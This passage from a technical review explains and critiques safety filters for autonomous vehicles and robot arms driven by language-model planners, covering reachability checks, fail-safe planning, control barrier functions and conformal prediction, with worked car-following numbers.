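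The 100% figures are based on little driving. Each run lasts 30 steps of 0.2 seconds, so 90 runs total nine minutes. Even if all the runs were independent, a system that crashed in 3% of such runs would still complete 90 without a crash about one time in 15. The runs were not independent, because each starting situation appeared three times.

### Whether SanDRA proves that an action is safe

SanDRA uses an enlarged option set, which can include states that a real car could not reach. An empty set therefore proves, within the filter's assumptions, that the action is impossible. Lin and colleagues describe an action as verified safe when the set is non-empty, but this check alone doesn't justify that description, because the set may contain only unreachable states.

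Even if the option set is exact, the controller can still execute an approved action unsafely. In the car-following case, "accelerate" passes a two-second check because gentle acceleration would satisfy it. If the controller then applied 6 m/s², the vehicle could crash.

A conventional trajectory planner can close both gaps. SanDRA can pass it the option sets, and the planner searches them for one specific trajectory. If that trajectory is drivable and avoids every position in the set-based prediction, it proves that a safe trajectory exists. If the planner finds none, the vehicle should treat the action as rejected. The option sets still save work by ruling out hopeless actions early and narrowing the search.

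In the traffic-light example, the planner found a trajectory for "decelerate, follow lane". However, it searched sets that SanDRA had calculated from other vehicles' most likely behaviour. To prove safety against everything those vehicles might do, the planner would have to find a trajectory that also avoids the set-based prediction.

The highway tests did not use this planning step. Instead, the simulator carried out each approved action with a built-in command, such as "faster". It has no emergency manoeuvre, so Lin and colleagues used a stronger version of "slower" as the fail-safe. The collision-free runs are encouraging evidence for set-based prediction, but they do not test the complete system described in the safety argument.

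### The horizon problem

Every check covers a limited time ahead, called its horizon. A plan can be free of collisions up to the horizon and still leave the vehicle in a state where a crash is unavoidable.

In the car-following case, suppose the car ahead brakes at 12 m/s² just as the ego vehicle begins to accelerate at 2 m/s². The car ahead stops 46.7 m from the ego vehicle's starting point. After two seconds, the ego vehicle has travelled 44 m and is moving at 24 m/s. A check that covers only those two seconds passes, because no collision has occurred yet. But braking at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle needs another 24²/(2 × 6) = 48 m to stop, and only 2.7 m remain. It hits the car ahead at about 23 m/s.

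A real filter would normally repeat the check several times a second with new measurements rather than commit to the whole two seconds, but this helps only if the horizon is long enough. Suppose the car ahead keeps its speed while the ego vehicle goes on accelerating. After 1.5 seconds, ignoring reaction time, the ego vehicle could no longer stop in time if the car ahead suddenly braked at 12 m/s². The table shows when a repeated check would first reject the order to accelerate.

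| Horizon | First rejection | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | After 3.9 s | No |
| 1.6 s | After 2.2 s | No |
| 2 s | After 0.6 s | Yes |

In the highway tests, SanDRA's set-based check had a horizon of 1.6 seconds. SanDRA had no collisions in those tests, but that does not rule out this problem, because the simulated cars may never have braked hard at the wrong moment. Its open-loop test, which had a 99.8% success rate, used a horizon of only one second, although results did not get worse when Lin and colleagues extended it to two.

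A longer horizon is only a partial solution. The time needed to stop rises with speed, so a two-second horizon may be enough at 20 m/s and too short at 30 m/s. Set-based predictions also spread out with time, so a long horizon can make a filter reject almost every manoeuvre in dense traffic. The better solution is to require every approved plan to end in a state where the vehicle can remain safe.

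### The proof by induction from a fail-safe plan

Magdici and Althoff, in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed that a vehicle should always have an emergency manoeuvre ready that can stop it without a collision. Pek and Althoff developed this into the method that SanDRA's safety argument relies on.

A state is invariably safe if the vehicle can avoid collisions from there indefinitely. A filter needs a set of such states, and any error must make the set too small, because omitting a safe state only makes the vehicle more cautious, while including an unsafe one would invalidate the safety proof.

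Pek and Althoff build the set from two groups of states: those in which the ego vehicle has enough distance to brake behind the car ahead, and those in which it has enough distance to swerve into the next lane, which must be free. At 20 m/s, with the braking rates and reaction time used for the safe-distance rule, braking requires 24.7 m. Swerving requires only about 18 m if the vehicle has to move 3.5 m sideways and can accelerate at 4 m/s² in that direction.

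The filter finds the last moment on the planner's trajectory at which the vehicle could still escape, keeps the trajectory up to that point and attaches a fail-safe manoeuvre that ends in an invariably safe state. The rest of the planner's trajectory does not have to be safe. The combined trajectory must avoid a collision whatever other road users lawfully do.

In the car-following case, if reaction time is ignored, the ego vehicle could accelerate for 0.5 seconds and then brake at 6 m/s². It would stop just behind the car ahead even if that car braked at 12 m/s² from the start. The filter therefore approves the acceleration followed by a full stop.

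The proof that this keeps the vehicle safe is by induction:

- At the start, the vehicle is standing still in a safe place. If the first plan passes, the vehicle carries it out. If not, it stays where it is.
- Later, the vehicle is always following a combined trajectory that has already passed. If a new one passes, the vehicle switches to it. If not, it continues with the old one, including the fail-safe manoeuvre at the end.

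In both cases, the vehicle enters the next round with a trajectory that has passed, so the same argument applies again.

Given the order to accelerate, the ego vehicle keeps accelerating and postpones braking as long as the car ahead keeps its speed, because each new check starts with slightly more room than in the previous worst case. After 1.5 seconds, no further acceleration passes the check, and the vehicle starts to brake. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, this happens after about 0.6 seconds, just as the plan breaks the safe-distance rule. Once the gap is large enough, new plans can pass and normal driving resumes.

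The filter thus lets the hallucinated decision take effect briefly and stops it before it becomes dangerous. Pek and Althoff tested the method on a BMW 7 Series. Their tests included random steering and acceleration commands, which are arguably worse than anything a language model is likely to produce.

The proof covers only lawful behaviour by other road users. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this guarantee legal safety, and as with RSS, it does not rule out every accident. Pek and Althoff leave out traffic behind the ego vehicle in its own lane, because following drivers must keep their distance. Another car could therefore still hit the vehicle from behind during a fail-safe stop.

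### Sets built from recorded motion

These methods need equations for the vehicle's motion. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) replace the equations with recorded data. In their system, GPT-4o directly outputs speeds and turning rates for a small robot, and the filter calculates an outcome set for each plan.

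The researchers first recorded 600 steps of the robot's motion in an empty space. For each step of a plan, the filter uses this recording to fit a simple linear model of how the robot will move from its expected position under the planned command. It then enlarges the result with three margins:

next set = linear model applied to the current set and command + noise + model error + allowance for gaps in the data

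The noise margin covers random disturbances within a known bound. The model error is the range of the linear model's prediction errors on the recorded data. The last margin covers motions between the recorded ones. It depends on the distance to the nearest recorded example and on the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how sharply the robot's response can change.

This constant is a weak point because the filter estimates it from the recording, and the sharpest change in 600 steps may be smaller than the sharpest change the robot can make. Hafez and colleagues assume they have enough data to bound it. Without that assumption, the calculated set might not contain every possible outcome, and the proof would fail.

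The filter next checks whether the outcome set overlaps an obstacle. It calculates a number v*, roughly the factor by which both shapes would have to be scaled to just touch. If the robot could be at 44 ± 1 m and an obstacle occupied 48 ± 1 m, v* would be 2. The shapes overlap whenever v* is 1 or less.

If there is an overlap, the filter tries to repair the plan. It calculates how v* changes with each command (the gradient), then adjusts the commands in small steps to push v* above 1 while keeping them within the robot's limits. The published algorithm subtracts the gradient, which would lower v*, so it probably contains a sign error. The guarantee would still hold, because the filter checks the adjusted plan again before using it. If the repair fails or takes longer than one time step, the robot returns to its previous safe plan.

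The safety proof uses the same induction, with every approved plan ending in a stop. The proof holds only if the outcome sets contain every possible motion and the collision check never misses an overlap.

Hafez and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a space with block-shaped obstacles and in a furnished house. GPT-4o planned three steps at a time, and the robot had no collisions in any reported condition. It could pass within 0.1 m of obstacles, whereas a filter that looked only one step ahead needed 0.5 m of clearance and still allowed some collisions. GPT-4o failed to produce a workable plan with some wordings of the prompt.

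In a laboratory test, GPT-4o planned five steps at a time for a JetRacer, a small model car. The car avoided several obstacles and reached its target. The test shows that the method can work on real hardware, but not how reliably, because the paper does not give the number of runs.

Applying the method to road traffic would be much harder. The obstacles in these tests did not move, and the proof assumes that the robot senses all of them instantly. A robot that stops among stationary obstacles stays safe, but a car that stops on a motorway can still be hit. Hafez and colleagues suggest using existing reachability methods for moving obstacles. They also note that a robot with limited sensing can remain safe if it detects obstacles from far enough away. The TurtleBot3 never exceeded 0.5 m/s, whereas a car travelling at 20 m/s that reacts in 0.4 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² would have to detect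 a stationary obstacle from at least 41 m away.

### Including the controller in the analysis

SanDRA and the data-driven filter check a planner's output while the vehicle is moving. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) instead calculates outcome sets for a vehicle and its camera-based controller together. This is difficult because the controller responds to pixels, while reachability analysis works with quantities such as position and speed. A learned world model connects the two. The method divides the possible states into cells and splits any cell where the images, and therefore the controller's actions, are too uncertain.

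The test cases were a braking system in CARLA and three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Such an analysis could show, before a drive, which starting states are safe for a particular controller. But the result applies to a real car only if the world model's images match what the camera would record. A planner based on a large language model is also far more complex than these controllers.

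## How does a control barrier function correct a command?

A reachability check projects a manoeuvre several seconds into the future. A control barrier function (CBF) lets a filter check a command using only the present state, because engineers account for future motion when they design the function. While the vehicle is moving, the filter only evaluates a short formula, and it can replace an unacceptable command with the nearest acceptable one.

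### The barrier and its condition

The barrier is the function h that marks out the safe set, h ≥ 0. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, used car-following as a main example. Their simplest barrier is the gap minus the distance the ego vehicle covers in a fixed time, called the headway. With a headway of 1.2 seconds,

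h = d − 1.2·v

In the car-following case, h = 30 − 24 = 6 m, so the ego vehicle has 6 m more than the headway requires.

The filter limits how fast h may fall. If ḣ is its rate of change,

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary of the safe set, h may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. With α(h) = 0.2·h, the 6 m margin may shrink by at most 1.2 m per second.

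The gap changes at the rate w − v, where w is the speed of the car ahead, and the ego vehicle's speed changes at the commanded acceleration a. Therefore

ḣ = (w − v) − 1.2·a

Both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, so the condition becomes −1.2·a ≥ −1.2, or a ≤ 1.0 m/s². The planner's command of 2 m/s² exceeds this limit.

This works only if the command appears in ḣ. For example, if h = d − 5, to keep the car at least 5 m behind the one ahead, then ḣ = w − v. This doesn't contain the acceleration, so the condition doesn't limit it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a remedy, which is to define a second function, h₁ = ḣ + p·h with p > 0, and apply the condition to h₁ instead. As long as h₁ stays non-negative, ḣ ≥ −p·h, so h stays non-negative too. In this example, the closing speed can then never exceed p times the distance left before the gap shrinks to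 5 m.

### Why the vehicle stays in the safe set

The proof uses a theorem by Nagumo from the 1940s. For a smooth h, a system stays in the set h ≥ 0 exactly when h is not falling at any point on the boundary. The barrier condition ensures this because α(0) = 0.

The car-following case shows the same thing with numbers. If h falls as fast as the condition allows, then ḣ = −0.2·h, and the solution is

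h(t) = 6·e^(−0.2t)

The margin is 4.9 m after one second, 2.2 m after five and 0.8 m after ten, but it never reaches zero. Any sequence of commands that obeys the condition leaves at least this much margin, so a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays in it (the set is forward invariant).

As with safety filters in general, the barrier proof requires no assumption about the planner. Du and Chan model a hallucination as an error in the language model's output whose size is probably limited. The barrier proof doesn't require this limit, although a proof that the vehicle settles into steady motion may require it.

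Some older barrier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. In the car-following case, that would forbid any acceleration, even with a kilometre of free road between the two cars. The modern condition lets the vehicle use up its margin gradually. It also helps the vehicle return to the safe set. If a measurement error lets h fall to −1 m, the condition requires h to rise by at least 0.2 m per second.

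The engineer chooses how quickly α grows. With 0.4·h instead of 0.2·h, the command to accelerate at 2 m/s² would barely pass at first, and the filter would intervene later and more sharply.

### The filter as an optimisation

Many commands usually satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the planner's:

minimise (a − a_planner)² subject to (w − v) − 1.2·a ≥ −0.2·h

With a single command and a single barrier, the filter outputs the smaller of a_planner and (w − v + 0.2·h)/1.2. Here it cuts the planner's 2 m/s² to 1.0 m/s². It would leave a command to hold the current speed unchanged.

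Suppose the planner keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the car ahead keeps its speed. The limit falls as the ego vehicle gains speed and the gap shrinks. The ego vehicle reaches 20.8 m/s after 2.3 seconds, and the filter then slows it gently. It settles at 20 m/s, 24 m behind the car ahead. Without a filter, it would crash after about 5.5 seconds.

A real vehicle also steers, and it needs barriers for other cars and lane edges. The problem is then a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear limits. A computer can solve it in milliseconds or less. The limits are linear because each command appears in ḣ only multiplied by a coefficient, as in the term 1.2·a here.

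However, barriers can conflict, for example when one requires braking and another requires a swerve that the tyres can't provide at the same time. Ames, Xu and colleagues designed separate barriers for following distance and lane keeping and left combining them for later work. The 2019 paper describes an experiment in which a small wheeled robot stayed in its lane while keeping its distance from a robot ahead.

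### When the brakes are not strong enough

The filter described so far relies on the vehicle being able to carry out any command. Suppose that the car ahead brakes at 12 m/s² from the start, the planner still commands 2 m/s², and the ego vehicle can brake at no more than 6 m/s².

| Time | Speed of car ahead | Ego speed | Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20.0 m/s | 20.0 m/s | 30.0 m | 6.0 m | 1.0 m/s² |
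| 0.3 s | 16.4 m/s | 19.8 m/s | 29.5 m | 5.7 m | −1.9 m/s² |
| 0.6 s | 12.8 m/s | 18.9 m/s | 28.0 m | 5.3 m | −4.2 m/s² |
| 0.9 s | 9.2 m/s | 17.4 m/s | 25.9 m | 5.0 m | −6.0 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | 5.6 m/s | 15.6 m/s | 23.1 m | 4.5 m | −7.6 m/s² |

After about 0.9 seconds, the condition demands more braking than the vehicle has. No available command satisfies it, so the optimisation has no solution and the guarantee lapses, although h is still about 5 m. (The last row assumes that the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can from then on.)

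If the ego vehicle keeps braking at 6 m/s², it stops about 4 m behind the car ahead, after h has dipped just below zero. But the filter doesn't guarantee this. If a stationary lorry were 30 m ahead instead, h would again be 6 m, because this barrier doesn't account for the speed of the vehicle in front. The ego vehicle needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it would hit the lorry despite starting from a state that the barrier defines as safe.

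The filter still has to output a command when the optimisation has no solution. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), which tests VLAs on robot arms, adds a slack variable that allows the command to break the condition. The filter then always returns a command, but it may be unsafe. Other filters trigger an emergency stop, which helps only if the vehicle still has room to stop.

### Building the braking limit into the barrier

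The formal definition of a CBF rules out this failure by requiring that at least one *available* command satisfy the condition in every state of the safe set. The headway barrier would meet this requirement if the car had unlimited braking, but it does not for a real car, whose braking is limited.

Ames, Xu and colleagues therefore derived barriers for car-following with limited brakes. They calculate how much of the gap the ego vehicle would lose if both cars braked as hard as they could, and subtract that along with the headway. If the headway and reaction time are left out to keep the formula short, the braking rates used here give

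h = d − v²/12 + w²/24

This is the safe-distance rule turned into a barrier. It starts at 30 − 33.3 + 16.7 = 13.3 m. If the car ahead brakes at 12 m/s²,

ḣ = −v·(1 + a/6)

ḣ is zero when a = −6 m/s², so full braking always satisfies the condition while h is non-negative. At the start, the filter would require braking of 5.2 m/s² in response to the hard-braking car ahead, and it could never require more than 6 m/s². If the car ahead held its speed, the filter would allow an acceleration of 0.8 m/s². For the stationary lorry, h is −3.3 m, which correctly puts that state outside the safe set. A real barrier would also have to include the reaction distance.

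Ames, Xu and colleagues compared the two types of barrier in simulation. A car with a target speed of 22 m/s started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind another car doing 10 m/s. With the headway barrier, it kept its distance but exceeded the limits on acceleration and braking, each set at a quarter of gravity. With the new barriers, it started braking earlier and stayed within every limit. They described finding such barriers for vehicles in general as an open problem.

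In the 2019 paper's general method, the engineer chooses an evasive manoeuvre in advance, such as hard braking or a swerve. For any state, h is then the smallest margin the vehicle would have if it started that manoeuvre immediately. The manoeuvre always satisfies the condition, so the optimisation always has a solution. The evasive manoeuvre is another form of the fail-safe manoeuvre, and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (a 2026 review) groups barriers of this type with filters that switch to a backup.

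The method has two drawbacks. Unless a formula gives the result, the computer has to simulate the manoeuvre during the drive and calculate how a slightly different state would change the result. The chosen manoeuvre also limits the size of the safe set, so a barrier that considers only braking excludes states from which a swerve would have saved the vehicle.

### The largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids the second drawback by considering every possible manoeuvre. *From Space to Time* (2025) describes it as a game between two players. One chooses the vehicle's commands, and the other chooses the disturbances, such as the behaviour of the car ahead. If l(x) is the margin in state x, for example the gap, the value of the game is

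V(x) = the smallest l the vehicle will ever have, starting from x, if both players choose as well as they can

If V(x) is negative, the other player can force a crash. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set. V also gives a fail-safe manoeuvre, because the safest command in any state is the one that pushes the vehicle most strongly towards higher V.

In the car-following case, V can be calculated by hand. In the worst case, the car ahead brakes at 12 m/s², and the ego vehicle's best response is to brake at 6 m/s². The smallest gap is then 13.3 m, the same value as the braking barrier above.

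In most other cases a computer has to find V. The standard method divides the states into a grid and starts with V = l at every point. It then works backwards in small time steps. At each step, it replaces the value at x with

min( l(x), best value the vehicle can secure at the next state x′ )

where the other player again picks the worst disturbance. A state next to a doomed state may thereby become doomed itself, and the unsafe region grows. The calculation ends when the values stop changing.

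The difficulty is the size of the grid. With 100 values per variable, the three-variable car-following case needs a million points, and a six-variable case needs a trillion. A junction where the ego vehicle and one other car each have two coordinates, a heading and a speed has eight variables and needs ten thousand trillion points. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) confirms that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, and *From Space to Time* puts the practical limit at five or six variables.

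A grid calculation is also too slow to repeat whenever the vehicle sees a new scene. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) trains neural networks in advance to approximate V, and one of its methods handles up to 13 state variables. Another learns a barrier for one moving obstacle at a time and combines the results, so the number of obstacles can vary, as it does in traffic. But two cars that a vehicle could avoid separately might still trap it together. A learned V also contains errors, so it lacks the guarantee of an exact calculation.

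### Barrier filters on vision-language-action models

Most published barrier filters for VLAs control robot arms. Given an instruction such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", an arm's VLA outputs small gripper movements.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS that works with an existing VLA without retraining it:

1. A separate vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to be in the way.
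2. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure the position of its surface.
3. The filter encloses the object in an ellipsoid and the gripper in another. The barrier h is the distance between them.
4. Twenty times a second, a quadratic program finds the movement closest to the VLA's that satisfies ḣ ≥ −10·h. This takes about 0.4 milliseconds.

The filter was tested on SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated scenarios created for the purpose, with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. Each scenario was run 50 times. The VLA was π0.5, a general-purpose model for robot arms. When the arm could move its gripper but not rotate it, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%. With rotation, the share rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. The arm also completed more of its tasks with the filter (68.1%, up from 50.9%, in the tests without rotation),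 partly because it knocked fewer things over.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, assuming that the filter has identified the right obstacle and that both ellipsoids fully enclose their objects. About a fifth of the runs without rotation still included a collision. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object or the detector misplaced it. To remove stray readings, the filter also discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre, which can make the ellipsoid too small. The barrier covers only the gripper, so another part of the arm can still hit something.

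AEGIS's collision avoidance rate varies widely between scenarios. In one group of eight, it ranged from 32% to 100%, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026). That paper's method, which applies the safety limits while the VLA is still generating its action, averaged 84% on the same group, compared with 75% for AEGIS. However, the arm took about 50% more steps.

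Filtering can also disrupt the planner. Hu and colleagues saw the arm behave erratically after it avoided an obstacle and ended up higher than it had usually been in its training data. The same could happen to a car that a filter has pushed into an unusual position.

Later designs address some of these weaknesses. VLAs often output several actions at once, and the *LIBERO-Safety* filter corrects them together instead of one at a time. In a test on a real arm, the filter steered the gripper around a bottle. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) and *VLPSA* (2026) extend protection beyond the gripper to more of the robot's body.

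### A filter that reads the planner's attention

AEGIS identifies the obstacle only once, at the start of a task, because the vision-language model is too slow to run continuously. If the obstacle then moves, the filter still guards its old position. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with KNOWS, a filter that takes some of its information from the VLA.

A robot arm has to touch its target, so a filter that treated every object as an obstacle would stop it from working. Park and colleagues found an attention head in the VLA π0.5 that reliably focuses on the object the arm is about to pick up. Attention heads are components that determine how much weight the model gives to each part of an image. KNOWS uses this head to identify the target and treats every other object as an obstacle. A separate detector finds and tracks the objects. If the attention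 doesn't clearly favour one object, the filter treats them all as obstacles.

KNOWS was tested on SafeLIBERO, with added scenarios in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds. The comparison filter received the obstacle's exact starting position from the simulator but never updated it. The table gives averages across the four groups of tasks.

| | No filter | Fixed obstacle position | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
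| Runs with a collision, still obstacles | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Runs with a collision, moving obstacles | 76% | 71% | 27% |
| Task completed without a collision, still obstacles | 16% | 59% | 57% |
| Task completed without a collision, moving obstacles | 21% | 26% | 56% |

KNOWS had far fewer collisions than the fixed filter when obstacles moved, a case where the fixed filter barely helped, but it did slightly worse when they were still. Reading the attention head takes 0.8 milliseconds, but the whole filter takes 49, just within the 50 available at 20 commands per second. Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical safety margin, not a formal guarantee, because they simplified the condition for proving that two ellipsoids are apart. If the optimisation has no solution, the arm stops.

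The filter in KNOWS relies partly on the VLA, the planner it is checking. It doesn't get its list of objects from the VLA, so an object that the VLA overlooks can still count as an obstacle. But the VLA determines which object the filter stops treating as an obstacle. If the VLA mistakes a glass for the cup it should pick up, the filter may exempt the glass just as the gripper moves towards it.

Some evidence suggests that the attention signal is weakest when the planner is going wrong. In 80 runs of long tasks, Park and colleagues measured how strongly the head focused on the correct target early in each run. If one successful run and one failed run were picked at random, the successful run would have the stronger focus 89% of the time. They suggest that weak focus could serve as a warning of failure. It also means that the exemption is least reliable in the runs where the filter matters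 most.

A driving filter doesn't need such an exemption because a car has no reason to touch anything, so the filter can treat every road user as an obstacle. Taking the obstacles or their speeds from the planner would save computing time, but the filter would then inherit the planner's errors. ORION often failed to mention a pedestrian in its lane, and a filter that used ORION's object list would have had no barrier for that pedestrian.

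A wrong speed does similar damage. In the car-following case, suppose the filter measures the gap correctly but uses the planner's hallucinated speed of 23 m/s for the car ahead, which would mean that car is pulling away. With the headway barrier, the limit on acceleration becomes (23 − 20 + 1.2)/1.2 = 3.5 m/s², so the filter leaves the command to accelerate at 2 m/s² unchanged. The filter solves the optimisation correctly, but the result depends on the hallucinated speed.

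### Evidence from road vehicles

Engineers have tested barrier filters on full-size vehicles, but with conventional controllers. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes tests on a heavy truck that controlled its own engine and brakes while a person steered. The researchers fed the truck a recording of another vehicle braking hard, and it responded as if that vehicle were in front of it. They calculated h from the recording to judge safety, so a failure would not have caused a crash. *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks* (2022) uses a filter of the type described above, which leaves the ordinary controller's command unchanged whenever that command satisfies the condition.

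Later work deals with groups of vehicles. *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons* (2025) uses a barrier with a minimum headway of 0.6 seconds to protect a line of trucks when the first one brakes abruptly. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) applies barriers to controllers that learned by trial and error. These barriers are recursively feasible, meaning that if the optimisation has a solution now, it will also have one at the next step.

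In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model wrote the barriers for a simulated car that had to stay in its lane. Different barriers for the same requirement produced the same driving, because the method limits the probability of leaving the lane and doesn't depend on the exact form of h. The result is encouraging for lane keeping, although the language model only described the safe set and did not drive the car.

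The evidence for barrier filters on VLAs therefore comes mainly from robot arms, and it does not cover the hardest part of the car-following case, which is braking early enough. In AEGIS, a command sets the gripper's speed, and the filter's model assumes that a command of zero stops the gripper at once. Under that assumption, the gripper can always stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. A car's pedals change its speed only gradually, and at 20 m/s it needs 33 m to stop even with full braking. A high success rate on SafeLIBERO is thus weak evidence that a filter for a VLA-driven car would start braking early enough.

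## What can statistical and learned filters promise?

Statistical filters don't need the formula for the safe set or the equations for the vehicle's motion that a control barrier function requires. They use a record of past cases with known answers to limit how often a model's output will be wrong. Learned filters use a network trained to judge which actions are safe. Both kinds can work with camera images or a language model's own scores, but their guarantees are mostly weaker than a proof that covers every situation within stated assumptions.

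### Conformal prediction with 99 cases

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version. Suppose the planner in the car-following case gives a probability to each of three actions, "accelerate", "keep speed" and "decelerate", and the engineers accept an error rate α of 10%. They would proceed as follows:

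1. Collect n = 99 calibration cases, which are scenes that the model did not see in training and for which the right action is known.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. A score near 1 means that the model had almost ruled out the right action.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
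4. In a new scene, keep every action whose score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the set contains every action with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose the planner wrongly predicts that the car ahead is pulling away, and assigns a probability of 0.55 to "accelerate", 0.30 to "keep speed" and 0.15 to "decelerate". The set then contains "keep speed", which is the right action, and "accelerate", which leads to a crash.

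The 90% figure follows from counting. If nothing distinguishes the new scene from the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the lowest 90 with 90% probability. This holds even if the model is poor. With random scores, the sets would still contain the right action 90% of the time, but they would be too large to be useful.

### An average over scenes

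The counting argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order. Random, independent samples of the same traffic meet this assumption, but consecutive video frames do not because they resemble each other. The assumption can also fail when a car calibrated in dry weather later drives in snow, or because the car's own actions affect which scenes it meets next.

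Even with perfect exchangeability, the guarantee holds only on average across scenes. Suppose 90 of every 100 scenes are ordinary and the other 10 contain a half-hidden pedestrian. A filter meets a 90% guarantee if its set contains the right action in every ordinary scene and in none of the pedestrian scenes. By contrast, a barrier proof covers every scene that meets its assumptions, including rare ones.

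Engineers would prefer a 90% promise for each individual scene. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that such an exact promise is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. A detailed scene practically never occurs twice, so engineers can't tell from the record how often the model gets it wrong.

The promised success rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, about 6% of calibration sets would give a true success rate below 85%, because the engineers happened to collect easy scenes. More cases reduce this risk.

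### How SafePath chooses a path

Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea (2025), in *SafePath*, applied conformal prediction to a language model that plans paths. Their system has three stages:

1. A first language model reads a text description of the scene and proposes several paths, each with six waypoints over three seconds.
2. A second language model receives the paths as a multiple-choice question. The probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and so on become the scores, and a threshold from 5,000 calibration cases determines which paths stay in the set.
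3. If one path remains, the vehicle drives it. If several similar paths remain, the system picks the one that collides with the smallest share of the other road users, according to their predicted movements. If the paths differ too much, or none remains, a person takes over.

A similarity threshold determines how often the system hands a decision to a person. With an error rate of 10%, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 increased the share of decisions handed over from zero to 35%. Doula and colleagues used 0.85 in their main tests, so the system never handed over a decision. It measured similarity with Sentence-BERT, a network that compares the meaning of texts. Such a network may rate two lists of coordinates as similar even if one path clears an obstacle and the other clips it.

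In the open-loop test on nuScenes, SafePath's average collision rate was 0.13%, compared with 0.44% for GPT-Driver, an earlier language-model planner. An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the system, gave these collision rates:

| Version | Within 1 s | Within 2 s | Within 3 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model only | 0.07% | 0.15% | 1.10% | 0.44% |
| With the collision comparison, no conformal step | 0.08% | 0.18% | 0.34% | 0.20% |
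| Complete system | 0.04% | 0.12% | 0.24% | 0.13% |

About three-quarters of the improvement came from comparing predicted collisions, which is an ordinary geometric check. The language model's confidence was a poor guide to safety. In another test, choosing the path with the highest confidence gave a collision rate of 0.47%, compared with 0.37% for choosing a path from the set at random.

The remaining improvement, from 0.20% to 0.13%, is uncertain because the labels conflict. The ablation lists a 30% error rate for every row. The appendix reports exactly the middle row's figures for the complete system at a 30% error rate, and the last row's for the complete system at 50%. If the appendix is right, these rows compare two settings of the complete system and do not isolate the conformal step. The lowest collision rate would then come with a guarantee of only 50% that the set contains a safe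 path.

Doula and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in highway-env with 10 sequences of 100 frames. SafePath had a success rate of 98%, compared with 73% for GPT-Driver. Its average time to collision was 100 frames, the full length of a sequence, compared with 85 for GPT-Driver. The success rate can't be the share of sequences without a crash, because 98% isn't possible with ten sequences. It may be a share of the 1,000 decisions. Ten sequences are also too few to establish safety.

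### Why a safe path in the set is not enough

SafePath's first theorem states that the set contains at least one safe path with a probability of at least 1 − α. The second states that the path the system finally chooses is safe with the same probability:

P(the set contains a safe path) ≥ 1 − α, therefore P(the chosen path is safe) ≥ 1 − α

The second statement does not follow from the first. Suppose a pedestrian hidden from the cameras by a parked van steps out. Path A passes 1.5 m from the van and misses the pedestrian, while path B passes 0.7 m from it and hits them. The paths are similar, so the system chooses between them itself. It has not detected the pedestrian, so both paths have a predicted collision share of zero, and it may choose B. If every scene were like this and the system always broke ties in favour of the straighter path, B, the set would contain a safe path 100% of the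 time and the car would hit a pedestrian every time.

The proof in the appendix considers three cases. If the paths differ or the set is empty, a person takes over, and the proof assumes that the person acts safely. If the set holds one path, that path is safe whenever the set contains a safe path, so choosing it adds no error. But the 90% figure doesn't apply to one-path sets on their own, and a model that hallucinates confidently will tend to produce such sets.

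The mistake is in the third case, where several similar paths remain. The proof assumes that similar paths are similarly safe, which is what it needs to show. This case was probably the usual one in the tests. With GPT-4 as the second model and an error rate of 10%, the sets held an average of 4.82 paths out of apparently five, so the conformal step removed very few of them. Doula and colleagues report that SafePath reduces uncertainty by 77%, but this seems to be the drop from 4.4 paths with a standard conformal method to the single path that SafePath picks.

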